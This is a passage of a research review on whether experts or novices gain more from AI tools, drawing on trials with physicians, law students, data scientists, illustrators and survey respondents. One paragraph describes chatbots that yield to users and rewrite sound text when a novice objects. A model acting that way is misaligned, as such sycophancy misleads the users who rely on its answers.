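A rubric for justifications should score good reasoning highly even when the conclusion is wrong. A lawyer, for example, may write an excellent brief and still lose because the facts are against her client.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored doctors' reasoning with a grid. For each case, the doctors named up to three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. Findings and next steps earned two points if completely correct and one if partly correct.

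In an invented case, a 60-year-old woman has been short of breath since a long flight. She has a cough, a mild fever and one swollen calf, but her chest X-ray is clear and her blood oxygen is normal. The cause is a blood clot in the lung. Two doctors fill in a simplified grid with room for two diagnoses.

| Part of the answer | Maximum | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible diagnoses | 2 | Clot and pneumonia: 2 | Clot: 1 |
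| Supporting findings | 4 | Flight and swollen calf for a clot, cough and fever for pneumonia: 4 | "Short of breath": 1 |
| Opposing findings | 4 | Clear X-ray against pneumonia, nothing against a clot: 2 | None: 0 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 | Pneumonia, plausible but wrong: 1 | Clot: 2 |
| Next steps | 2 | CT scan of the arteries in the lungs: 2 | "A scan": 1 |
| **Total** | **14** | **11 (79%)** | **5 (36%)** |

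Doctor A gets the diagnosis wrong but scores more than twice as high as Doctor B, and the scan she orders would reveal the clot. If the final diagnosis were not scored, she would have 10 points out of 12 and he would have 3. Goh and colleagues included the final diagnosis in their main score, so that score measures mostly reasoning but also some accuracy.

Deciding whether a finding is "partly correct" takes judgment, so two doctors scored each case without knowing whether the physician had used AI. They discussed any scores that were more than 10% apart. Their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

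### Reasons in the text and reasons the user holds

A rubric can score only the written justification. That text is reasonable evidence of what people were thinking when they wrote it without help, but much weaker evidence when a chatbot may have written it.

Suppose Doctor B pastes the case into a chatbot and copies a perfect grid from its answer. His score rises from 5 to 14, but he may still not know why a clear X-ray counts against pneumonia. A colleague who takes over the patient benefits from the better notes whether or not Doctor B understands them. But if he doesn't understand them and a new test result contradicts the diagnosis, he can't work out which of his reasons still hold.

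Most trials of justification score only the text, without questioning users about it as Ma and colleagues did.

### Fifty physicians and a chatbot

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with 50 US physicians, mostly in internal medicine. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six cases based on real patients.

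In the table, attending physicians are fully trained and residents are still training in their specialty. The differences are adjusted for varying case difficulty and for each physician completing several cases.

| Physicians | Median score, without → with GPT-4 | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) | Adjusted difference in seconds per case (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 74% → 76% | 2 (−4 to 8) | −82 (−195 to 31) |
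| 26 attending physicians | 75% → 79% | 0.5 (printed as −9 to 1) | −73 (−204 to 58) |
| 24 residents | 74% → 76% | 3 (−6 to 11) | −76 (−284 to 131) |

GPT-4 made no clear difference to the quality of reasoning or the time per case. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but this could be chance (interval 0.7 to 2.8).

The interval for attending physicians, −9 to 1, appears to contain a misprint. It should extend about equally far on both sides of the estimate of 0.5, but it extends 9.5 points below and only half a point above. The reported p-value of 0.92 implies an interval of about −9 to 10, so the final 0 is probably missing. A reader who trusted the printed interval would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 could hardly have helped attending physicians.

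With the corrected interval, the trial can't show which group gained more. The residents' estimated gain is 2.5 points larger than the attending physicians', but a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that the true gain could be anywhere from about ten points smaller to 15 points larger. The order reverses in the unadjusted medians, which rose by four points for attending physicians and by two for residents.

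This is unsurprising for a trial of this size. Goh and colleagues planned it to detect an overall gain of eight points. A difference between two halves of the sample would have to be about 16 points for the trial to be equally likely to detect it.

Without GPT-4, attending physicians had a median score of 75% and residents 74%. Because the two ranks performed almost equally on this task, researchers might still learn little about expertise from a larger trial with the same kinds of participants.

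Both groups had room to improve, since GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% when the researchers gave it the full cases and a carefully written prompt. The physicians who used it therefore had a tool that could fill in most of the grid correctly, yet their grids were barely better than those of physicians without it.

Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, describe an analysis of chat logs that examined whether physicians' scores were related to how they questioned the chatbot. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summary or made short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. Perhaps what physicians did with the answers mattered more than how they asked.

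### Decisions about treatment

Treatment decisions often have no single right answer, whereas diagnoses usually do. If a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return for an appointment. Repeated scans may be best for someone with only a short time to live for other reasons. A good answer has to connect the choice to the patient, so the reasons make up much of what graders can score.

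*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested such decisions by randomly assigning 92 physicians to work on up to five cases in an hour, with or without GPT-4. In one case, a 72-year-old developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. The physician had to plan tests, decide whether to prescribe blood thinners and arrange monitoring. A strong sample answer earned 21 of the 23 available points, and a weak one earned 8.

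Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Both scores are low because the rubrics listed every answer a panel of experts considered reasonable, more than most people would write.

Physicians with GPT-4 gave better answers but spent about 119 seconds more per case (interval 17 to 221), or about a sixth more time than those without it. Barone and colleagues point out that the extra time could reflect useful deliberation or the burden of checking the tool's output. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain the higher scores, because a difference of 5.4 points remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

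Longer answers are a bigger concern because the rubric gave points for correct statements but took none away for wrong ones. A physician who listed three useful measures and three useless ones could score as high as one who listed only the useful ones. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, concedes that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored higher merely because they wrote more.

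In the published paper, adjusting for answer length reduced the difference from 6.5 points to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7), so about 40% of the gain was associated with longer answers. Some of that 40% may still be real improvement rather than padding, because an answer with more good reasons is naturally longer. The adjustment can't show whether the answers contained more mistakes.

Separate ratings of possible harm differed only slightly between responses written with and without GPT-4, giving little sign that physicians using it gained points by adding dangerous advice. One reviewer, who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4, judged 4.2% of responses with it and 2.9% of those without it highly likely to cause harm. The shares that could cause severe harm were 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

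The article gives no results by rank, although the sample included 67 attending physicians and 25 residents. The attending physicians probably gained something, because otherwise the residents would have had to gain about 24 points to produce the overall result. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that doctors who have finished their training can give more complete answers with AI, but it doesn't show whether they gain more than residents.

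The two trials may be consistent, since their intervals overlap and the true gain could be about the same in both. The treatment rubrics also left more room for improvement, and a tool that lists many options may help most when graders give credit for many options.

### First-year students and the parts of an argument

The evidence for novices is much stronger. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, studied 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance at a European university. Each student wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university's shop could sell more to former students.

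Some classes could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Some first played a short game that taught them to reason about cause and effect, while others played a version without the teaching. The four resulting groups had ChatGPT, the training, both or neither.

The researchers scored three parts of each argument from 1 to 5:

- **Coherent logic:** whether the steps follow from one another without contradiction.
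- **Mechanisms:** whether the text explains why a proposal would work. "New products will increase sales" scores 1. Saying that better products create an emotional connection, which leads people to buy more, scores 3.
- **Falsifiability:** whether the text says when the proposal would fail or what result would prove it wrong. "This strategy will increase sales" scores 1. A forecast of 30% more sales in six months, except among recent graduates on low salaries, scores 5.

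ChatGPT alone made students' arguments more coherent, by about 0.45 standard deviations, but it did not make students explain mechanisms or name conditions that would prove them wrong. The training improved explanations of mechanisms by about 0.55 standard deviations and the naming of such conditions by about 0.85, but it improved coherence much less than ChatGPT did.

Students with both the training and ChatGPT did better on all three parts than the separate effects would predict. Coherence, for example, rose by a further 0.48 standard deviations. This suggests that people get better reasons from a chatbot when they know what good reasons contain. If so, experts could have an advantage in justification that they don't have in accuracy. But a short training game doesn't make students experts, so the trial supports this only indirectly.

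The students did not get higher ratings for giving better reasons. Twenty master's students rated how well each recommendation would make former students notice the shop and buy from it. Without ChatGPT or training, the average rating was about 2.1 out of 5. ChatGPT raised it by 0.86 points, but the training did not raise it. Among otherwise similar texts, those that explained mechanisms or named conditions got lower ratings.

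That is partly because the marking rules rewarded concrete marketing tactics and gave no points for explaining when they might fail. In 180 words, a sentence about one idea's limits also leaves less room for another idea. An employer or teacher using such rules would conclude that ChatGPT improves students' work and that training in reasoning doesn't, although the training produced the deeper arguments.

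ChatGPT still raised ratings by 0.36 points after the researchers accounted for coherence, the number and variety of ideas, and features of the writing, so style alone does not explain the gain.

The trial is less precise than its large number of students suggests, because the researchers assigned 13 whole classes, not individual students, to the four groups. Ordinary differences between classes could explain some of the smaller effects. GPT-5 scored the three parts of each argument 30 times, and averaging those scores reduces random variation but not any consistent preference for AI-like prose. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

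The trial had no group of experts using ChatGPT. Three experts, including a marketing professor and the shop's manager, wrote recommendations without AI, and ChatGPT made the students' texts more similar to theirs. But a novice can produce a text that resembles an expert's without being able to defend it, and Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the students learned anything.

### Law students of different ability

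Legal work is useful for studying justification because lawyers have to argue for their conclusions in writing. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 University of Minnesota law students four tasks typical of a junior lawyer. Each student did two tasks with GPT-4 and two without it, and graders did not know which work was done with GPT-4.

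| Task | Grade out of 4, without → with GPT-4 | Change in grade | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a lawsuit | 3.14 → 3.31 | +0.17 | 39 (24%) |
| Contract | 3.00 → 3.24 | +0.24 | 22 (32%) |
| Section of an employee handbook | 3.20 → 3.26 | +0.07 | 8 (21%) |
| Memo advising a client | 2.92 → 2.85 | −0.07 | 29 (12%) |

GPT-4 saved time on every task, but only the contract improved by a statistically significant amount. The memo depended most on legal reasoning, because students had to read four court cases and advise a company whether to put an allergy warning on its product. GPT-4 did not improve the memos, so its small benefits in this trial came mostly from better drafting rather than better justification.

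To find out who gained, the researchers used each student's unaided grade on one task to predict their grade on another. When students wrote the complaint without GPT-4, those who scored one grade point higher on another task scored about 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, the difference shrank to 0.16. For the contract, it shrank from 0.56 to 0.19. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 helped weaker students most on these two tasks.

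Using a different task to measure skill helps guard against regression to the mean, but this comparison has another weakness because it assumes that all the tasks measure skill equally well. Students who used GPT-4 for the complaint and contract did the handbook section and memo unaided, so the researchers had to judge their skill by those two tasks. For students who wrote the complaint and contract unaided, the researchers used the grade on each to predict the grade on the other.

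The paper's figures cast doubt on this assumption. Unaided grades on the handbook section and memo did not reliably predict each other. If these grades are poor measures of skill, they would also be poor predictors of grades on the complaint and contract, even if GPT-4 had helped every student equally. The finding that weaker students gained most is therefore less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

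The tool saved slow and fast students roughly the same amount of time. If the finding on quality is right, the tool narrowed differences in quality on two tasks but not differences in speed.

An earlier study of law exams, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), found a stronger pattern. GPT-4 improved students' answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not their essays, which require them to argue for a conclusion. Students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal from GPT-4, while those at the top did worse with it than without it.

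In *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, Duncan reports that in a study of 48 students, scores rose by 45% for weak students and fell by 20% for the best. If the researchers sorted students by the same unaided exam they used as the baseline, regression to the mean would exaggerate both changes.

Newer tools improve legal reasoning more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared work done without AI to work done with o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, or Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. The 127 students each did two tasks under each condition (Michigan Law, 2025). Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and o1-preview also deepened the analysis. GPT-4's failure to improve the client memos is therefore a poor guide to what later models can do. But we can't tell from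 an average improvement whether weak or strong students gained more.

Another trial at Minnesota did look at this, with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Students first had to combine several legal sources into a summary of a rule, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Those who used AI for this wrote summaries 50% to 70% better and finished faster.

Later, all the students used AI to revise a memo they had written without it. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that students had only 20 minutes for the revision and that their ranking stayed the same, although their scores moved closer together.

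A strong draft could get worse if its author accepts changes that make a precise argument more general. But all the students revised with AI, so the trial had no hand-revised drafts for comparison, and some of the narrowing may be regression to the mean.

None of these trials included practising lawyers. Even the best student in a class may be a novice in the area of law that the task concerns. The results reflect differences in ability among people in training, and a senior lawyer might use the same tools quite differently.

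### Do novices gain accuracy and experts gain justification?

Novices plausibly gain mainly accuracy from AI, while experts gain mainly better justifications. An expert who is usually right has few errors to correct, but she may not state her reasons or may forget to mention a finding that counts against her view. A tool can remind her of that finding, and she knows enough to judge whether the reminder is right. A novice can become more accurate by copying the tool's correct answers without understanding why they are correct.

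It is also plausible that novices gain more, because they have few reasons of their own and the tool writes reasons for them. Experts' reasons may already be nearly complete, which would leave them as little to gain in justification as in accuracy.

No published study appears to have measured speed, accuracy and justification in both novices and experts doing the same task with the same tool, so the claim has not been tested directly.

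The trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim. It measured all three outcomes in physicians of two ranks, but the article gives only reasoning scores and times by rank. The estimated gain in reasoning was larger for residents, contrary to the claim, but the estimates are far too uncertain to count against it. The two ranks are also poor stand-ins for novices and experts, because they performed almost equally well without AI.

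Another partial test is the MIT Solve experiment, in which experts and community screeners judged proposals. In *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, an article from the Foster School of Business, Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, says that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically and looked for evidence for or against them. They usually ended up agreeing with the suggestions, and the AI did not make the evaluation faster. More careful checking could lead to better reasons, but the researchers compared the screeners' decisions and did not score any reasons they might have given.

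Other evidence supports only parts of the claim. Attending physicians probably gained in the treatment trial, which fits the idea that AI can improve experts' justifications. But novices' justifications improve too, at least in writing, since ChatGPT made first-year students' arguments more coherent. These trials don't show that experts gain more.

A direct test would need roughly 600 to 700 physicians, many more than the existing trials had, to reliably detect a five-point difference between two groups' gains on a rubric like the one for diagnosis. This estimate is based on how much scores varied among the 50 physicians. Researchers would also have to group participants by their unaided performance on similar cases, not just by rank. They would need to question participants afterwards without the tool, because a novice who copied the AI's reasons could otherwise score as well as an expert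 who understood them.

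## Do experts use the tool to reason or to save effort?

Experts use the tool both to reason and to save effort. In the most detailed study of this question, half of the experts used an AI agent to work through a problem piece by piece, while others handed over the whole task and could explain nothing about the result. Novices handed over more on average, although some spent their whole session trying to understand the work. Knowing the subject seems to help people reason with a tool, but whether they do also depends on what they want from the task and how much time they have.

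### What each use predicts

Suppose two analysts have to explain why a shop's sales fell in March. The first asks a chatbot for possible causes, checks each against the sales records and rejects two. The second pastes in the question and forwards the answer. The first is using the tool to reason and the second is using it to save effort, but their manager might receive the same report from both.

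An expert's time, reasons and understanding can help show whether they are using the tool to reason or to save effort. The table compares each with what the same person would achieve without the tool.

| | Tool used to reason | Tool used to save effort |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Same or longer | Shorter |
| Quality of the reasons | Better | Same or worse |
| Understanding afterwards | Good enough to explain the result | Same or worse |

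A proper test would have similar people do a task with and without the tool, then question them about it. Few studies do all of this. In the treatment trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 took longer and scored higher, which is consistent with using the tool to reason, but the scores covered only their written answers.

A short time is also ambiguous, because an expert who already has a hypothesis may need only seconds to check it. *Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) describes earlier research on airport baggage screening in which experts appeared to use a tool to confirm their own hypotheses, while novices based their decisions on it. In the paper's own experiment, 11 physicians and 10 medical students used two versions of a tool for diagnosing broken arms. The two groups did not differ significantly in how the version affected them, but the experiment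 was too small to rule out a real difference.

### What logs, recordings and surveys can show

Logs record what people typed, clicked and accepted, and when. They can reveal extreme cases of saving effort. If someone asks for an explanation of an error and requests new code a few seconds later, they probably haven't read the explanation. Other behaviour is harder to interpret. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) points out that a long pause can mean either confusion or deep concentration.

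In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work, so researchers can hear why someone accepted or rejected an answer. But people may work more carefully than usual when someone is watching. These studies also tend to be small, because each session takes hours to run and analyse.

Researchers can use surveys to ask hundreds of people about their motives, but people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professionals how involved they normally stay when they work with AI, then rated their actual involvement on the same five-level scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. Of the eight experts, three were less involved and five were more. The question was about their usual work and the study task was unfamiliar, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a survey alone could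 make novices look more engaged than they are.

### Twenty professionals with the same agent

The professionals had 30 minutes to predict which employees would leave, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists that normally allows several days and no AI. The trap was that the data didn't record who had left, which led the agent to make circular predictions.

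A notebook was complete if it contained all four required parts, and valid if it avoided errors such as this circularity. The researchers scored understanding separately, using five questions.

Experts' understanding averaged 51%, compared with 22% for novices. Four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, but only one of ten novices could. Experts' notebooks were slightly more valid (59% compared with 50%), but novices' notebooks were about 15% more complete. Half of the novices produced a fully working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts.

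The experts varied so much that their average describes few of them. Some had the highest understanding scores in the study, but three of the eight scored zero. No novice scored above 60%. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that the true gap in understanding between experts and novices could be anywhere from nothing to more than 60 points.

The way people began the task helps explain these differences.

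| How they began | Experts | Novices | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the instructions | 3 | 6 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 1 | 5 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke the task down | 4 | 1 | 18% | 65% |

The four experts who broke the task down also steered the agent's method and corrected its work when they reviewed it, and no other participant did all three. Ten of the 12 novices left the implementation to the agent, compared with three of the experts.

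One senior designer, a novice at data science, sent only two prompts. He pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan, then asked whether the result met the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he scored zero on understanding. A senior data scientist gave the work to three subagents (agents that each handle part of a task) and did not look at their intermediate steps. He ran out of time before he could review the result. A junior data scientist answered every question about his work correctly but completed only an eighth of the notebook.

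Across all participants, understanding had a correlation of 0.73 with observed involvement but was only weakly linked to expertise. But involvement was not enough for people who lacked the background. Another senior designer spent his session asking about concepts, built almost nothing and could not recall the details afterwards.

People who understood more finished less. The seven with the highest understanding completed 30% of their notebooks on average, compared with 76% for the other 11. Part of this trade-off may come from the scoring, because people who had not reached a step did not have to explain it. The 30-minute limit probably matters too, since with a full day the junior data scientist might have both understood his work and finished it.

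Expertise did little to help participants avoid the trap. Among the participants who built a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices submitted one with the circular flaw, and none of these 11 noticed it. The only two participants who recognised the problem were expert data scientists.

In a second exercise, participants also missed errors when they reviewed a flawed analysis by themselves, without AI. Most noticed errors stated openly in the text, but nobody noticed that the text misdescribed correlations of almost zero, although checking the numbers could have revealed this. Weak checking therefore doesn't always mean that someone is relying on a tool.

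The study is also limited because its participants all worked for one company and rated their own expertise. Nobody did the main task without the agent, so we can't tell whether it raised or lowered anyone's understanding. The researchers treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, but the findings show fairly clearly that experts can use the same agent in very different ways.

### Students with and without a time limit

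The earlier study by Ma and colleagues followed 36 graduate students in a US course on data science for product managers. The researchers split the students into more and less experienced halves based on their self-rated programming and data-science experience. The students worked in Google Colab, an online notebook for writing code, with Google's Gemini assistant built in.

In class, students had about 15 minutes for each of four tasks, such as cleaning a dataset, and used AI for only some of them. Experienced students scored significantly higher than less experienced students when working without AI, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly when they used it.

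For homework, students could use AI on every task and had about two weeks for each assignment. Technical experience again predicted grades, and each additional point of experience was associated with a grade about six points higher. Experience with language models and confidence in communicating did not predict grades.

This suggests that AI can reduce the advantage of experience when time is short, perhaps because it quickly gives everyone the basic code. With more time, experienced students can improve on that code. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a real gap in the timed tasks with AI. All the homework allowed AI, so the study can't show whether AI widened or narrowed the homework gap.

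The students' logs suggest that less experienced students used the tool differently from more experienced ones, but no more often. Both groups used AI in about 36% of the steps the researchers identified.

- **Planning:** Of the experienced students' requests for help with planning or improving their work, 43% came when they had run into difficulty. For less experienced students, the figure was 64%.
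- **Explanations:** The pattern reversed for requests to explain something. Difficulty prompted 75% of these requests from experienced students and 57% from the others.
- **Code:** When students used AI to write code, the step succeeded 90% of the time for experienced students and 79% for the others.

Experienced students with high grades also wrote better prompts. Their prompts were about twice as likely to contain features such as a clear instruction, the necessary background or a task broken into parts.

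Students' responses to one common error show why knowledge helps. Without the exact column names in a dataset, Gemini often wrote code for columns that did not exist. An experienced student looked up the correct name, "#current_players", and put it in the prompt, which fixed the error. A less experienced student pasted in the error message and told Gemini not to use columns that didn't exist. When this failed, the student tried several other wordings and then gave up on the question.

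The less experienced student put in considerable effort but did not know what information Gemini lacked. Someone who only counted prompts might mistake this for dependence on the tool, or even for careful reasoning.

These comparisons are tentative. A language model labelled the steps in the logs, and a researcher who checked a sample found about 75% of the labels correct. The study did not test whether the differences in how the two groups used AI were statistically significant. Experienced students may also have earned better grades because they were more skilled at data analysis, rather than because they used AI better.

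### Programmers inside and outside their own field

Experienced programmers also keep closer control when they know the subject. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience use coding agents on tasks they had chosen themselves. The nine who worked within their area of expertise all carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three who worked outside their area let the agent lead the implementation and did not always review its code, but they watched what the program did and sometimes overruled the agent, for example by refusing to let it install extra software.

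All 13 were experienced programmers, so general skill doesn't explain the contrast. Knowledge of the task may explain it, but so may the stakes, since a programmer might check production code more carefully even if she knew no more about it. Five of the nine who reviewed everything were working on software that their employers used in production, while the three who let the agent lead were working on exploratory research or an open-source project.

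Huang and colleagues surveyed another 99 experienced developers. Of these, 35 said they valued agents for increasing their productivity, and 67 named qualities they wanted in the software, such as correctness and readability. Many experts therefore want to save time without lowering their standards. The survey recruited people active in AI-related projects, so the respondents were probably enthusiastic about AI.

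### Illustrators who stopped early

An experiment with illustrators gives the clearest evidence that skilled people use AI to save effort. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. All of them worked without AI on the first picture. For the second, a randomly chosen 168 could use an image generator, while the other 51 again worked without AI. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

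The researchers recorded the artists at work and had experts rate the unfinished pictures at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 0 to 100. Artists who used AI averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that artists without AI took an hour to reach. Further work with AI added less and less, and by 60 minutes another 15 minutes brought no clear improvement. Artists without AI kept improving until about 120 minutes. Among those who worked for the full time, quality with and without AI did not differ significantly.

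Access to AI reduced working time by an average of 24 minutes. Average quality rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. We would expect these results if people used AI to save effort.

AI does not seem to have changed the artists' attitude to effort, although the paper's title suggests that it weakened their motivation. With or without AI, they were about three percentage points more likely to stop when their improvement over the previous 15 minutes was ten points smaller. With AI, they reached the point of small improvements sooner.

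Chen and colleagues also conclude that many artists gave up quality to save time, but the evidence for a deliberate trade is weaker than it sounds. With AI, 77% of artists worked for less time, 36% produced a worse picture than before, and 30% did both. If AI made no difference and quality varied by luck from one picture to the next, about half of the artists would do worse on their second picture, which is more than the 36% who did. Working less was also only slightly more common among artists whose quality fell (83%) than among those whose quality rose (73%).

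AI users saved similar amounts of time at every skill level, which the researchers judged by the quality of each person's first picture. The least skilled artists appeared to gain the most quality, but the differences between levels were not significant, and regression to the mean would exaggerate that pattern.

So skilled artists saved effort much as less skilled ones did, in a task where extra effort soon stopped improving the work. The experiment did not measure whether the artists could explain their choices, and an illustration can succeed without an explanation. The result may not apply to a diagnosis or a legal memo, where an extra half hour of checking could reveal a serious mistake.

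### Medical and social science students

The most direct evidence that knowledge changes how AI affects the reasons people give comes from two experiments by Matthias Stadler and colleagues. The first, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), randomly assigned 91 university students to use either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. The ChatGPT group found the work less mentally demanding but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations.

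The follow-up preprint, *Redistributing Epistemic Labor*, used the same question but compared medical students with social science students. Students in both groups used either ChatGPT-4 or Google. Both groups found the work less demanding with ChatGPT, but medical students gave stronger justifications with it than with Google, while social science students gave weaker ones.

The medical students saved effort and also produced better reasons, so this result does not fit either use of the tool alone. *Cognitive Offloading to AI*, a commentary that quotes the preprint, says that ChatGPT reduced all three types of mental load the researchers measured, including the effort of making sense of the material. One explanation is that the medical students spent less effort on finding and sorting information but could still judge what ChatGPT gave them. Social science students saved the same kind of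 effort but had less knowledge to help them spot a weak claim.

Medical students are not experts on sunscreen, so the preprint compares people with more and less relevant knowledge rather than experts and novices. Medical students may also care more about a health question and have more practice in judging medical evidence. Everyone worked on the same topic, and stronger written reasons do not show that students could have defended them later. The reversal is still hard to explain by effort alone, because ChatGPT made the work easier for both groups.

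### Motive, stakes and trust

In the study of 20 professionals, experts tended to trust AI more than novices did, with a correlation of 0.51 between expertise and trust. This suggests that if experts keep closer control, it is not because they trust AI less. Higher trust was associated with more confidence in the result and more satisfaction, but not with a more complete or valid notebook. Some novices who distrusted the agent still relied on it because they did not know how to do the work themselves.

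Whether people think critically when using AI may depend more on their trust in it for the specific task than on their general trust in AI. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The odds that they reported thinking critically roughly halved with each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and rose by about 30% with each additional point of confidence in their own ability. General trust in AI had no clear effect once the analysis took these ratings into account.

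People who were more confident in themselves also reported that AI saved them less effort in applying and evaluating its answers. This would fit experts who use the tool to reason. But confidence is a poor measure of expertise, as the overconfident participants in Caplin and colleagues' photograph experiment showed. The survey also relied on self-reported critical thinking, and confident people may be more likely to say that they thought critically.

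The workers' explanations suggest that motive and stakes mattered as well as knowledge. Of the 319 people, 116 said they thought critically to avoid harmful results, such as faulty code or a professional suspension. Another 55 said they didn't because the task was trivial, and 44 because they lacked time. One salesperson said he used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results. Another 58 people had trouble checking the answer, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

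People do not always check an AI tool's work more closely when the stakes are higher. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than the others to approve six of the seven types of agent action in the survey without close review. They may have used agents more heavily or had better safeguards elsewhere, so the comparison does not show that high stakes make people careless.

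The same survey suggests that many developers choose between speed and understanding. About 80% used agents to finish tasks faster, and 64% to avoid tedious work. But 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The amount of independence developers gave their agents also varied far more between developers than between types of work. Wu and colleagues did not test whether more skilled developers made different choices.

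An expert's choice can also change with the task. One data scientist in the study of 20 professionals said that in his daily work he just reads summaries of what an agent has done. In the experiment, he explored the unfamiliar data himself and steered the agent closely. The data scientist who used three subagents said he was working as he usually did. Both trusted AI and knew the subject well, so neither trust nor expertise explains why they behaved differently.

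Experimental evidence also suggests that motive matters. Petrova (2026), in *Competitive students use ChatGPT to memorize trivia instead of actually learning*, reports on a study that gave students different goals for learning with ChatGPT. Those told to focus on understanding learned more than those told to outdo other people. Because the researchers set the goals, the study is better evidence of cause than a survey. But the participants were learners, and an expert with a deadline may respond differently.

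Experts' knowledge probably causes part of the difference between them and novices, because it lets them notice what a tool has missed and use its answers to build a better argument. It explains less convincingly who makes the effort, since novices sometimes work hard with a tool and learn little, and experts may hand over a task they could have done well. No experiment reviewed here gave experts and novices the same task under different goals or stakes, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

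## When do experts gain more than novices?

Experts are most likely to gain more than novices when a tool's suggestions vary in quality and telling good ones from bad takes knowledge of the subject. Two large studies, one of small businesses in Kenya and one of programmers, found larger gains for stronger or more experienced users. But neither study measured knowledge directly, and novices seem to have gained more in some other experiments with open-ended tools.

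### Framing, judging and revising

A novice can do well with a tool that outputs a label by accepting every answer. That approach doesn't work for open-ended output, such as a legal brief or a business plan, because the user has to describe the problem, judge which parts of the answer are good, and tell the tool what to change.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) argues that subject knowledge helps at all three steps. In the paper's invented example, two lawyers use the same AI tool on housing discrimination cases. The tool provides a template for arguing that the landlord discriminated on purpose. The senior lawyer knows that courts in her area respond better to arguments about a policy's effects, so she changes the approach. She also notices a legal exemption that the tool missed. The junior lawyer copies the template, misses the exemption and recommends going to court.

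Both lawyers would get equally good help with formatting a complaint or finding a cited case. An therefore proposes that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts on routine tasks, acting as an "equalizer", and widens it on complex tasks, acting as an "amplifier". Routine tasks have clear criteria and familiar solutions, while complex ones are ambiguous and require judgment.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users could widen the gap further. A brief improves when the chatbot rewrites a bad paragraph because an expert objected to it, but the chatbot may just as readily rewrite a good paragraph that a novice objects to, making the brief worse.

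This argument is conceptual. An based it on published studies and informal observations of about 10 to 20 colleagues at a Beijing software company. The colleagues did different tasks, and nobody compared their work blind. An presents the observations as a source of hypotheses and says experiments comparing the two effects directly are still scarce.

Some of the published evidence also supports the argument less than An suggests. An cites the slowdown that METR measured among experienced programmers in early 2025, but that trial had no novices, and a slowdown doesn't show that experts gain more. The argument also needs a measure of task complexity that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise we could call a task routine whenever novices gain more and complex whenever experts do, and no experiment could prove the argument wrong.

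### Consultants inside and outside the tool's competence

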